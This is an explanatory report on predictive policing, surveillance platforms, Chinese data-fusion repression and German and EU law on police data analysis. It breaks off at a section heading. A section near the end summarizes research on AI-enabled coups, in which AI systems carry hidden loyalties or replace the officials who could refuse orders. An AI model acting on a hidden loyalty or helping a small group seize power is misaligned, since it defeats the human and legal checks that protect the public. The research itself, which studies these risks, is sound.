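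Los Angeles police ran a program called LASER alongside PredPol. It began in 2011 and eventually covered 16 of the city's 21 police areas. Analysts drew zones around clusters of gun crime, and officers were supposed to spend spare time there. The consultancy that helped design LASER reported that homicides in the first area to use it fell from 36 to 16 in a year. This result covers only one area and one year, and the consultancy had received about $413,000 from the program.

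*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, was less favorable. In 2018 violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent in the rest of the same areas. Police recorded 138,498 hours in the zones that year, but 51 percent of those hours came from cars that were not in service. Three zones contained police buildings, so cars parked outside a station counted as patrols. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported that the office found the department's data inadequate for judging the effect of either program.

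The best-supported explanation for any crime reduction in these trials is that a visible police car in a troublesome place deters some thieves. Four attempts to measure the benefit of forecasting software have not proven that it chooses those places better than a cheap map by enough to change the amount of crime.

### When patrols produce the data

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles campaign group, argues that predictive policing programs rely on data from racial profiling and target poor people and people of color, Courthouse News reported. If police look for crime mostly in some neighborhoods, they will find it mostly there, and software that learns from the resulting records will send them back.

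Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offenses a month. North starts with six patrols and South with four, for no good reason, and each patrol discovers five offenses a month. North therefore records 30 offenses and South 20. If police assign the next month's patrols in proportion to those records, North gets six again and South four. The records seem to confirm the original choice each month, and nothing corrects it. If police instead move one patrol each month to the district with more recorded crime, South has no patrols and no recorded crime by the fifth month.

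Now suppose the offenses are burglaries, and victims in each district report 40 a month wherever the patrols are. Each patrol discovers another five, as before. The outcome depends on how police use the numbers.

| Source of records | How police assign patrols | Recorded in month 1 (North, South) | Recorded in month 5 (North, South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | In proportion to records | 30, 20 | 30, 20 |
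| Patrols only | One moves to the higher district each month | 30, 20 | 50, 0 |
| Patrols and victims | In proportion to records | 70, 60 | 65, 65 |
| Patrols and victims | One moves to the higher district each month | 70, 60 | 90, 40 |

Victims' reports make crime records more accurate if police patrol districts in proportion to recorded crime, but not if they always favor the top-ranked district. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved a more general version of this result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They showed that reports from the public weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. To correct for this, they proposed giving less weight to crimes that police discover in places they visit often.

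*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) used a national health survey to estimate drug use in Oakland, California. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while police records of drug crime were concentrated in a few mostly nonwhite and poor neighborhoods. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published method on the police records and found that it would have sent officers to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

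The usual reply is that PredPol said it did not use drug crimes. In Los Angeles it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police learn about from victims and rarely discover on patrol. The trial data give this reply some support. If patrols had been inflating the records, the share of recorded crime inside the software's squares should have risen once officers began to visit them. In Southwest it fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent. That could be chance, but it fits deterrence better than a runaway feedback loop. Victims' reports are also biased, however, because people who distrust the police or fear deportation may not call them.

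Some of the same researchers later examined arrests during the Los Angeles trial. They found no statistically significant difference in the racial makeup of those arrested on software days and analyst days. Officers made more arrests inside the software's squares, roughly in line with the additional crime there. This is reasonable evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal, but it does not show that the existing pattern was fair, since both kinds of day involved the same police department and crime reports, and many of the same streets.

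### Lists of people

In March 2013 Chicago police compiled a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence, using a computer model designed to predict who would be murdered. For each person, the model counted how many people arrested with them had later been killed, and how many victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. Recent arrests counted for more. The model estimated that some people with many such links were at thousands of times the general public's risk. Its developers thought these estimates were unreliable, so they capped the score at 500. Police commanders then added and removed names.

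People on the list faced a much higher risk of homicide, but the list was nearly useless for predicting who would be killed. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found that 3 of the 426 people on it became homicide victims in the following year, more than 200 times the rate for residents with no criminal record. But Chicago had 405 homicides that year, so the list missed 402 of the victims, and more than 99 percent of the people on it were not killed.

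People on the list were as likely to be shot or killed as similar people who were not on it. Headquarters had given commanders little guidance, and more than two-thirds of the crime-strategy presentations that the researchers watched did not mention the list. Officers mostly made contact with the people on it, who were 39 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded interaction with police.

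They were also 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that figure rests on only nine arrests. Chicago police explained that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. If so, they were using a list of potential victims to find suspects. Saunders and colleagues point out that the arrests may have been correct, in which case the list helped solve crimes without preventing any. The forecasts later improved. According to the developers, 29 percent of the top 400 people in the fourth version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That number combines shooters with people who were shot, and police ought to treat the two very differently.

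LASER also ranked people by points. A person received five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for a past handgun arrest, five for any violent crime on their record and one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. In 2017 the department began adding five points for every recent violent-crime arrest and every recent gun incident. Each police area was to pursue the 12 people with the most points as "Chronic Offenders". The department's written instructions did not define a quality contact, though staff said it meant an encounter connected to a gun. The sociologist Sarah Brayne observed during fieldwork with the department that points for contacts could create a feedback loop, because each stop raised a person's score and the higher score justified another stop.

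Police used Palantir's software to review candidates and produce a bulletin on each, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. Palantir says it does not support predicting whether a person might commit a crime. That is hard to reconcile with this use of its software, although analysts, not the software, awarded the points under police rules.

The Office of the Inspector General found that police often ignored the formula. Two of the eight areas it visited did not use the points at all, and 112 of the 637 people in the database had a score of zero. Among those with detailed scores, 44 percent had one arrest for violent crime or none, and about half had no gun arrest. Officers often could not find the people they were looking for, and about 70 percent of recorded attempts to check on somebody's parole or make contact failed. The office found one misconduct complaint that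 arose from someone being on the list and one lower-level use of force connected to the list. For about half of the recorded activities, including most arrests and stops, the office could not determine whether they were related to the program.

The lists had a real but uneven coercive effect, and police kept too few records to measure it well. Most people on the Los Angeles list seem to have had little or no police contact because of it, while police visited a few of them many times. The Chicago list measurably increased police attention without reducing violence. Even an inaccurate list could have these effects, because an officer needed only a name and a reason to look. Some areas of Los Angeles left out the bulletins' warning that a listing was not grounds for a stop or an arrest.

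### What police use now

In 2024, *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, in the magazine *Police Chief*, described enthusiasm for predictive policing as dating from "a few years ago". Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020, when its police chief cited the cost during the pandemic. Chicago abandoned its list in late 2019, after publishing scores for almost 400,000 people with names removed. Santa Cruz, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020. Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023.

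Much of the technology survived under other names. ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company, bought HunchLab in 2018. Now called SoundThinking, it has hired Geolitica's engineers and sells ResourceRouter, which directs police patrols. Los Angeles police told the inspector general that they would move to "precision policing", which combines intensive crime analysis with more work with residents. A department can keep ranking places under that label, and it would take a trial to show whether its rankings had improved.

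Some British forces have also dropped predictive tools. Kent stopped using PredPol in 2018, after five years, and said it was difficult to show that the software had reduced crime. The Kent trial could not have shown whether it had, because patrol officers never saw the forecasts. London's Metropolitan Police scrapped its Gangs Matrix, a scored list of supposed gang members, in 2024, two years after conceding that it had operated the list unlawfully. But Amnesty International's British branch reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that at least 33 forces had used some form of prediction, 32 of them for places and 11 for people. Amnesty wants a ban because it says the data reflect discriminatory policing. The government is instead funding prediction for places. In August 2025 it announced £4 million toward a crime map of England and Wales that, by 2030, would use AI to forecast where offenses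 will happen.

Palantir's police work in Britain mostly involves combining data. Bedfordshire Police has tested a Palantir system called Nectar that joins records from several police databases into profiles of individuals. Documents obtained by the news organization Liberty Investigates in 2025 indicated that the profiles could include information about race, health, political opinions and sex life. Police said the project was exploratory and used only information they already held lawfully. Nectar raises the same worry as the Los Angeles bulletins even if it makes no forecasts, because both put a person's police history in one place for an officer to act on.

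Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It is separate from the German court rulings on police data analysis, which concern joining records.

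The ban would probably not cover PredPol's squares, since the European Commission's guidance generally treats forecasts about places as outside it. But police could break the ban if they used a neighborhood's score to judge the risk posed by a particular resident. The points in LASER came largely from arrests and gun incidents, so a force could argue that it was not relying "solely" on profiling and that the ban did not apply. Chicago's first list might also fall outside the ban, because its model predicted who would be killed and the ban covers only predictions of who will offend.

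Systems that score a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling fall under the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which require testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The proposal left the ban unchanged.

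## Do these platforms shift power toward the state?

Chicago's list of people at risk brought them more police attention without reducing the shootings. The broader fear about surveillance platforms is similar: they may strengthen a government's hold over people whether or not they improve its work. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A government can coerce only as many people as it can afford to find, and it needs many officials to cooperate in finding them.
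2. Joined records and automated analysis lower the cost of finding people and the number of officials who must take part.
3. Legal and political limits have not tightened to make up the difference.
4. So a government can coerce more people, or choose them more precisely, with the same staff.

The argument applies even to a well-meaning government, which would gain the same ability and could pass it on to a worse one. It depends on the assumption that finding people takes up a large part of the effort and expense of coercion.

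### What it costs to follow someone

In the 2012 US Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones*, police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a hidden GPS device. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated what 28 days of tracking would cost by other methods, counting an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. The last column of the table divides $1 million by their figures.

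| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour | People followed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 | 5 |
| One car with two agents and a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 | 14 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 | about 4,200 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint, at 2009 prices | $30 | $0.04 | about 33,000 |

Almost all of the cost is wages. Five agents on duty around the clock for 28 days work 3,360 hours, and on the FBI's 50-hour week that takes about 17 people. The GPS device takes four hours of work, because two agents spend an hour attaching it and another hour removing it. The beeper saved much less, since two agents still had to sit in a car and follow the signal.

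Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment, of reviewing the data and of acting on it. These costs limit how many people an agency can arrest. If reviewing a month of GPS data costs $100 and an arrest costs $1,000, then $1 million pays for 5 arrests with tracking by car and about 750 with GPS. Even if tracking and review became free, the same money would pay for only 1,000 arrests, because each arrest would still cost $1,000.

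The gain in ordinary enforcement is smaller, because few arrests required a month of covert pursuit. If finding a person takes 10 hours of staff time, and arresting, transporting and processing him takes 30, a platform that cuts the search to one hour lets the same staff make 29 percent more arrests.

ICE's recent growth fits this picture. In July 2025 Congress gave the agency about $75 billion, including $45 billion for detention. The Department of Homeland Security announced in January 2026 that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. The number of people in its detention centers rose from about 40,000 to about 70,000 over roughly the same year, according to the research group TRAC. ICE already had ELITE and a prototype of ImmigrationOS by then, and Congress evidently still thought that a shortage of officers and beds was holding it back. The software still matters, because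 a list of good addresses is more useful to an agency with twice as many people to send to them.

### Fewer people who have to agree

An operation that needs 17 agents depends on the cooperation of 17 people, any of whom might object, leak or work slowly. Older searches also depended on clerks, because an investigator who wanted a record from another office had to ask someone for it, and that person could ask why.

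Brayne (2017), in *Big Data Surveillance*, described how new surveillance tools changed police work in Los Angeles. She spent two and a half years interviewing and observing 75 people in the police department and related agencies, and reached some divisions before they had adopted the tools, so she could see the work change. Officers could draw a boundary on Palantir's map, or name a person or a car, and request an automatic alert on their phones whenever a new warrant, police stop or license plate read matched. Previously, they could learn someone's whereabouts in real time only by tailing him, getting a tip or running into him.

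The alerts extended to people police had never met. A suspect's relative, lover or co-worker could appear in the suspect's network diagram, and officers could ask for an alert the next time that person had contact with the government. The department drew on data from repossession agencies, toll passes and utility bills, and staff told Brayne they were working on adding call records from pizza chains. Officers' own searches also became data. One detective told Brayne that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught." He checked how often other officers had searched for a name and took a high count as a sign of guilt.

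Brayne classed the point scores and crime forecasts as largely the old police judgments with numbers attached. She saw the automatic alerts as partly an extension of old practice and partly new. In her view, the deepest changes were the merging of outside data and the inclusion of people who had never had direct contact with the police. Staffing remained a constraint. One officer said that ideally each person on the list of chronic offenders would have an officer assigned to him, but the department was short of people and money, so it sent undercover units to watch some of those with the most points.

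Officers also resisted the technology, most effectively when it was used to track them. Every patrol car had a device that could report its location every five seconds, but the department left the devices off because the police union objected. A captain could not make officers trust the crime forecasts either, since many insisted they already knew where the crime was. Most civilians in the same databases did not know they were included, and they had no union to object for them.

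One official can now do a lot alone. In the Maine lawsuit, a single agent's entry about an observer was apparently enough to have her stopped at the border. But an officer at the crossing still had to stop her, and an arrest, detention or deportation needs many more people.

### Whether the limits kept up

Bankston and Soltani wanted the law to make surveillance harder when technology makes it cheaper. Under their rule of thumb, if a new method is at least ten times cheaper than the old one, courts should treat it as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy. Beeper tracking would not count as a violation, because it costs about 40 percent as much as covert car pursuit, but GPS tracking would, because it costs less than half a percent as much as beeper tracking. They admitted that the threshold of ten was somewhat arbitrary. A harder problem is that a federated search costs almost nothing,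 so the rule would cover nearly every platform, including one that only saves a detective from walking between filing cabinets.

Some limits on police surveillance have tightened. Five of the nine justices in *Jones* wrote that long-term tracking of a car could itself violate privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the strongest privacy protections used to be "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because long surveillance was too expensive for most cases. Germany's constitutional court ruled against two police data-analysis laws, and Los Angeles and Chicago gave up their scored lists of people after public criticism. Limiting how agencies combine records they already hold lawfully has proved harder. In a later book, Brayne called the existing legal frameworks "anachronistic and inadequate" for this kind of police work, as quoted in The New Rambler's *Nightmarish Implements*.

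### Measuring the effect in China

The best measurements of how digital surveillance affects state coercion come from China, where the government installed the same systems in different places at different times. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, a national police program that began in 1998 and connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and train stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

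Xu compared about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, that had completed the first phase by 2005 with some 280 that had not. From 2006, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4 to 12 percent more in counties that had the system, depending on the statistical method. The 40 prefectures are the ones that received ministry awards for excellent work, so their police may already have been more motivated than others. Xu's lower estimate partly addresses this problem by adjusting for each county's spending the year before.

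The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. The average Chinese county had 0.13 recorded political detentions a year, and the pilot counties had about 0.1 more, so the number almost doubled. That is about 60 more detentions a year across all the pilots, though the database, compiled for a US congressional commission, surely misses many cases. The gap between the pilot counties and the others had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that citizens may have learned to hide, but could not test either idea.

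Xu explains the pattern by arguing that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone content with schools, clinics and farm subsidies. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Consistent with this, welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the system, and the shortfall was slightly larger than the extra spending on security. People who were never arrested therefore also missed out on some welfare spending.

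In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied a later technology, facial recognition. They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest (the count given in MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*) with almost three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

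It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced protest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police don't control. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. In places with an average stock of facial recognition contracts, such weather was followed by substantially more unrest. Each additional standard deviation of contracts weakened that effect by about a quarter, and by more than 60 percent if police had also bought many cameras. The one-quarter estimate is only borderline significant, and the economists warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

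Xu found that governments with better surveillance spent more on policing, so they did not coerce more people for the same money. But Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. The studies cover different periods, and a camera that recognizes faces replaces more patrol work than a database of hotel guests. The later study better supports the claim that technology replaces officials, though it shows a drop in hiring, not a smaller police force.

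There is also some evidence that the effect wears off. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring at first makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday matters, but that this fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

### The system in Xinjiang

The most extreme known use of data fusion is in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained, by common estimates, a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch had the German security firm Cure53 reverse-engineer the phone app that officials use with the platform.

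The code listed 36 types of people officials should pay attention to. Reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, not socializing with neighbors and having any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, on one's phone. Much of the logic consisted of simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the registered owner of the car. The app also assigned tasks to officials, had them report back and scored their work. The system therefore monitored officials as well as the public, which makes it harder for them to quietly refuse.

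Reverse engineering reveals a program's rules but not how often officials act on them. Documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later in 2019 give figures for one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and held another 706 on criminal charges. In total, they detained about two-thirds of the people flagged, possibly for no more than having an app on their phones.

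Xinjiang's government still spent heavily on staff, camps and checkpoints while using the platform. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security jobs advertised there in about a year from 2016. Xinjiang is strong evidence that combining data can help a state decide whom to coerce, but it gives little reason to think that a state can do so cheaply.

American companies supplied part of the technology. In September 2025 an Associated Press investigation, based on leaked emails, procurement records and corporate documents, concluded that American firms had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. The firms it named included IBM, Dell and Cisco, which said they had followed export laws. Xu had already mentioned lawsuits in which Chinese political prisoners accused Cisco of equipping the Golden Shield. According to the AP, the Chinese company Landasoft,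 a former IBM partner, later made the software behind the Xinjiang platform. Landasoft had worked with i2, the link-analysis tool that the data broker ChoicePoint bought in 2005 and IBM acquired in 2011.

### What carries over to democracies

Two studies of exports suggest that institutions in the buying country make a large difference. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern. The first two groups also bought at times when their political institutions were weakening in other ways. That timing does not show that the technology caused the decline, since a leader who is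 dismantling the courts may also buy surveillance tools.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, looked at what governments did after receiving technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and compared each recipient with similar countries that had not received it. They found that the technology helped autocracies filter the internet, shut it down and target people for what they wrote online, but had no effect in democracies. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of their work, adds that democracies whose leaders have weakened courts and civil society, such as India, seem more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media.

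Both results are reassuring about the average democracy, but less so about one whose checks are weakening, because technology bought when those checks were stronger will still be there. The results also don't measure what American critics of ICE worry about most, which is deportation. Internet shutdowns and arrests for online posts affect voters, who can punish a government for them. People facing deportation cannot vote, so elections protect them only through other people's votes. The relevant check for them is the courts, which have acted in Oregon, but only after the arrests.

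The mechanism Xu describes carries over best from China. A government that can identify individuals no longer has to treat a whole group alike, for better or worse.

### The case for better information

Supporters of these platforms can argue from the same observation, since a state that does not know whom it is looking for may still use force, and will use it on more people. Xu cites research by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon on Bulgaria and Iraq under dictatorship, which found that Bulgaria's secret police replaced mass repression with surveillance and selective arrests as they learned more about individual citizens. The same logic applies to legitimate policing, where officers who have the right address have no reason to knock on every door in the street.

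If a neighborhood sweep disturbs 20 bystanders for every wanted person and a search by name disturbs two, an agency looking for 100 people disturbs 2,000 bystanders by sweeping and 200 by searching. At these rates, precision reduces harm to bystanders unless it leads the agency to pursue at least ten times as many people. The benefit can also disappear if officials use precise data to plan sweeps, as the Oregon testimony about ELITE suggests they did. Nor does precision protect people who should never have been wanted, such as the political prisoners China accurately targeted.

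Better records can also expose abuse by the state. The Los Angeles police became so interested in data partly because of a court-supervised agreement with the US Justice Department, which followed scandals in the 1990s and ran from 2001 to 2009. It required the police to build a system for spotting officers at risk of misconduct, and much of their habit of sharing data developed from there. Brayne notes that supporters also offer data as a remedy for racial bias, because a forecast based on reported crimes may be fairer than an officer's hunch. But software did not change the racial makeup of arrests in the Los Angeles trial, which suggests that using data does not automatically reduce bias.

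These platforms also help police solve crimes they otherwise would not. In one case, someone left a body near a remote tourist attraction, where a license plate reader had recorded three plates in the relevant hours, one from nearby Compton. Police linked that car's registered owner to a gang at war with the victim's, obtained a warrant, searched the car and arrested a suspect. In another case, they found the car used in a series of copper wire thefts by searching for plates recorded near all three sites. Brayne called such tools "plainly useful", according to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship. A state that cannot catch murderers also leaves people exposed to violence, and poor neighborhoods suffer most.

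This is a strong case for letting police search plate reads after a murder, but a weaker one for keeping records of everyone's movements for years in one system with alerts, since the murder search needed only a few hours of records from one place. In Brayne's account, most of the useful examples involve police looking for a person after a crime, while most of the practices that trouble her involve police watching a person in case something happens.

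### What the vendor gains

Some of the power a platform creates goes to the company that makes it. A police captain told Brayne, in praise of Palantir, "I promise you they're gonna take over the world." At industry conferences, she found that salespeople often demonstrated a military use and asked whether the police would like something similar. She had expected the police to describe their problems and the salespeople to offer solutions, but this happened less often. Vendors that sell this way influence what departments think they need.

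Vendors also gain from the use of their products for repression. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about 49 percent more software within two years of their first contract with police in a place that had just seen unrest, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Government data and money help such firms improve their products, which gives them a reason to want more such customers.

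A company also gains influence by designing the software. It decides how many clicks each search takes, whether a filter is on by default, and whether there is a field for the legal basis of an arrest. Officials can work around these choices, but most people usually use software as it comes. And because ICE depends on code that only Palantir may change, Palantir has more say over the system's price and direction than an ordinary contractor would.

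Palantir does not decide whom ICE arrests. The government sets the policy, has the officers, and can investigate, regulate or refuse to pay its supplier. Palantir also earns much of its income from governments, so it has a lot to lose from displeasing them. The AP's account of Landasoft shows that a seller may have little control after a sale, since a former partner can make a similar product for a customer the seller would not want. On the present evidence, the vendor gains money and influence over how officials work, while the power to coerce stays with the state.

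### If software replaced the officials

The platforms discussed so far help officials do their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, considers what could happen if AI replaced those officials. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and some coups have failed because enough of these people refused. If AI systems could do the work, a small group could seize or keep power without their cooperation.

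"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone at the company that builds the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which would shift a great deal of power to the company. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. The paper recommends that governments and developers design AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, have outsiders test for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions.

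One objection is that this would take much longer than the argument implies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations adopt even very capable AI slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because they must first change their rules and habits. They were writing about AI in general, not responding to Davidson and his colleagues. The failure of RAVEn, the analytics platform that many ICE agents stopped using, is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But slow adoption depends partly on institutions that insist on caution, and a leader who wanted obedient software would try to remove those institutions.

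Arrests are another obstacle to replacing officials with software. Software can read files, rank names and write reports, but people still have to make the arrests, and ICE's hiring suggests that this takes many of them. Human refusal may also be a weaker check than Davidson and his colleagues assume, since officials in many countries have carried out terrible orders. If so, replacing officials with software would remove less protection.

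A state could also weaken that check while keeping its officials. Officials using the Xinjiang app still did every job, but the app assigned them people to investigate and recorded whether they had done so.

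## Which laws limit joining and buying personal data?

Germany's constitutional court has given the clearest ruling on when a state may join records it already holds lawfully. Police in Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The state legislature passed a law authorizing such analysis a year later. Hamburg copied most of that law in 2019 but never used it. Civil-liberties groups challenged both laws, and in February 2023 the court found them partly unconstitutional.

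The English text of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes hessenDATA as the state's officials presented it. The platform automatically copied three police databases, one of which covered every case the police handled, including witnesses and victims. It also drew on telephone traffic data, lists of phones near particular cell towers and the contents of seized phones. Some 2,099 people had access and used it in around 14,000 cases a year.

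### Why joining lawful records is a new intrusion

Hesse's law covered only data that the police had already obtained lawfully. The Court held that analyzing this data still interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data is included. German judges derive this right from the constitution's protection of personality and dignity.

Under purpose limitation, an authority may reuse old data as a lead if it is doing the same task and protecting the same interests as when it collected the data. If the purpose is new, the judges ask whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the data again for that purpose by similarly intrusive means. For example, police who tapped a phone in a kidnapping case could not reuse the recordings to look for a stolen bicycle.

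The German judges thought purpose limitation too weak on its own, because analysis can produce knowledge that none of the original records contained. A witness statement, a phone's presence near a cell tower and a shared car may each reveal little about someone, but together they can show where that person goes, with whom and how often. The judges noted that purpose limitation dates from a time when people compared files by hand, which limited how many they could compare. Police buy analysis software to escape that limit. Justice Alito had also observed, in the American GPS case, that the old protections were practical. The German judges turned this observation into a requirement that the legislature provide more justification for more capable software.

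How much justification a search needs depends mainly on how intrusive its data and method are. A search is less intrusive if the law limits it to one police force's own records, excludes people who gave no cause for suspicion, or requires officers to add each file by hand. It is more intrusive if it uses biometric data or data from the internet. Looking up a known name is only mildly intrusive. It is much more intrusive to search openly for statistical anomalies or to use software that rates how dangerous a person is. Forecasts about places are generally less intrusive than conclusions about people.

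| What the law lets the software do | What the police must show |
|---|---|
| Analyze broad data with few limits on method, so that it can build profiles or cast suspicion on uninvolved people | An identifiable danger to an especially weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Analyze data under real limits on sources or methods | Either an identifiable danger to a considerable interest, or an especially weighty interest |
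| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, or flag only places | That the use fits the purpose limitation rules |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts that show what kind of incident threatens within a foreseeable time and point to particular people who are probably involved. General experience, such as a belief that burglars live in a certain district, does not count.

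The Hesse and Hamburg laws allowed the police to analyze almost any data by almost any method to prevent serious crimes, even when they saw no specific danger of one. Hesse replied that its officers used the software more cautiously than the law required, only after a serious crime and when they expected more like it. The judges considered everything the law allowed, including the use of technology that the police did not yet have. They struck down Hamburg's rule and gave Hesse until September 30, 2023 to replace its own, which it could use until then only under strict conditions.

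Officers in Hesse relied on the prevention rule in about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases each year. The other 2,000 fell under a separate rule for averting dangers, which the judges left in force because the complaints against it were inadmissible. For the same reason, they did not review the transparency rules or whether the states had properly limited the reuse of old data.

A legislature that wants to let police analyze data without an identifiable danger must now write the limits into the statute. The statute must specify which datasets may enter the platform, rule out self-learning systems, restrict how far the software may search by itself, and allow only qualified officers to use it. Police must label data from wiretaps and similar measures beforehand so that the software can exclude it. They may settle technical details themselves but must publish those details.

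### German law since the judgment

The judgment set off a wave of legislation. Legislatures that had never authorized such software now had a description of what a valid law would contain. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, counts nearly three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' data powers in which the Court also required changes to the law without prohibiting the instrument.

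Critics doubt that legislatures followed the judges' ruling. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the options the judges offered, above all the choice of which data to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before any officer runs a search, and that the laws set neither a time limit nor a threshold for storing it. If Botta is right, an agency could violate the constitution by merging the data, even before anyone searches it.

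Four states had contracts with Palantir in 2026, and they have gone different ways.

| State | Legal position | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Amended its law in 2023; a second complaint has been pending since June 2024 | Uses Gotham as hessenDATA |
| Bavaria | A complaint has been pending since July 2025 | Runs to April 2027, with up to four one-year extensions |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Amended its law in late 2025; the Court declined a complaint in February 2026 | Moving to the German company Celonis in 2027 |
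| Baden-Württemberg | Legislature has authorized automated analysis | Government is keeping the contract |

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil-rights organization that won the 2023 case, brought the complaints in the first three rows. According to the GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, Hesse's new law still leaves essential rules to the police, and Bavaria's police used their version of automated data analysis for at least a year with no legal basis. The Court has not ruled on either complaint. North Rhine-Westphalia's legislature rewrote its law before the Court reached the third complaint. The Court declined that case, which left the new version untested, and the state's data protection commissioner doubts that it is lawful, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a page on the news site netzpolitik.org.

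North Rhine-Westphalia announced on November 24, 2026 that it was switching from Palantir to Celonis. The state's interior ministry said Celonis had won a Europe-wide tender on better terms than Palantir's, according to a report in the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Celonis's software, Lens, will also gather details about a person from many databases and link them. Schmalenberg (2026), in *Palantir greift NRW-Entscheidung für Celonis an*, reports that Palantir attacked the decision and warned of security risks. The switch answers worries about dependence on an American company, but Monroy (2026) points out in *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* that it does little for the people in the databases. In Baden-Württemberg, Green party members voted overwhelmingly to cancel the Palantir contract at once, but the Green premier kept it.

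Politicians who want to stop using Palantir often want the data analysis to continue. The constitutional test does not depend on the vendor's nationality, except where foreign or private software raises the risk of manipulation or leaks. Hannah Ruschemeier wrote in September 2026 that proprietary systems, wherever the vendor is based, can also remove bureaucratic delays that served as a check on the police.

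Saxony passed a police law with extensive new surveillance powers in 2026. The Left and the Greens have challenged Berlin's law in that state's constitutional court. The federal government has introduced bills to give data-analysis powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, which the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) called largely unconstitutional. The Bundestag notice *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned on October 20. European law adds further duties. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026) concludes that tools like these usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

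### What American agencies may buy

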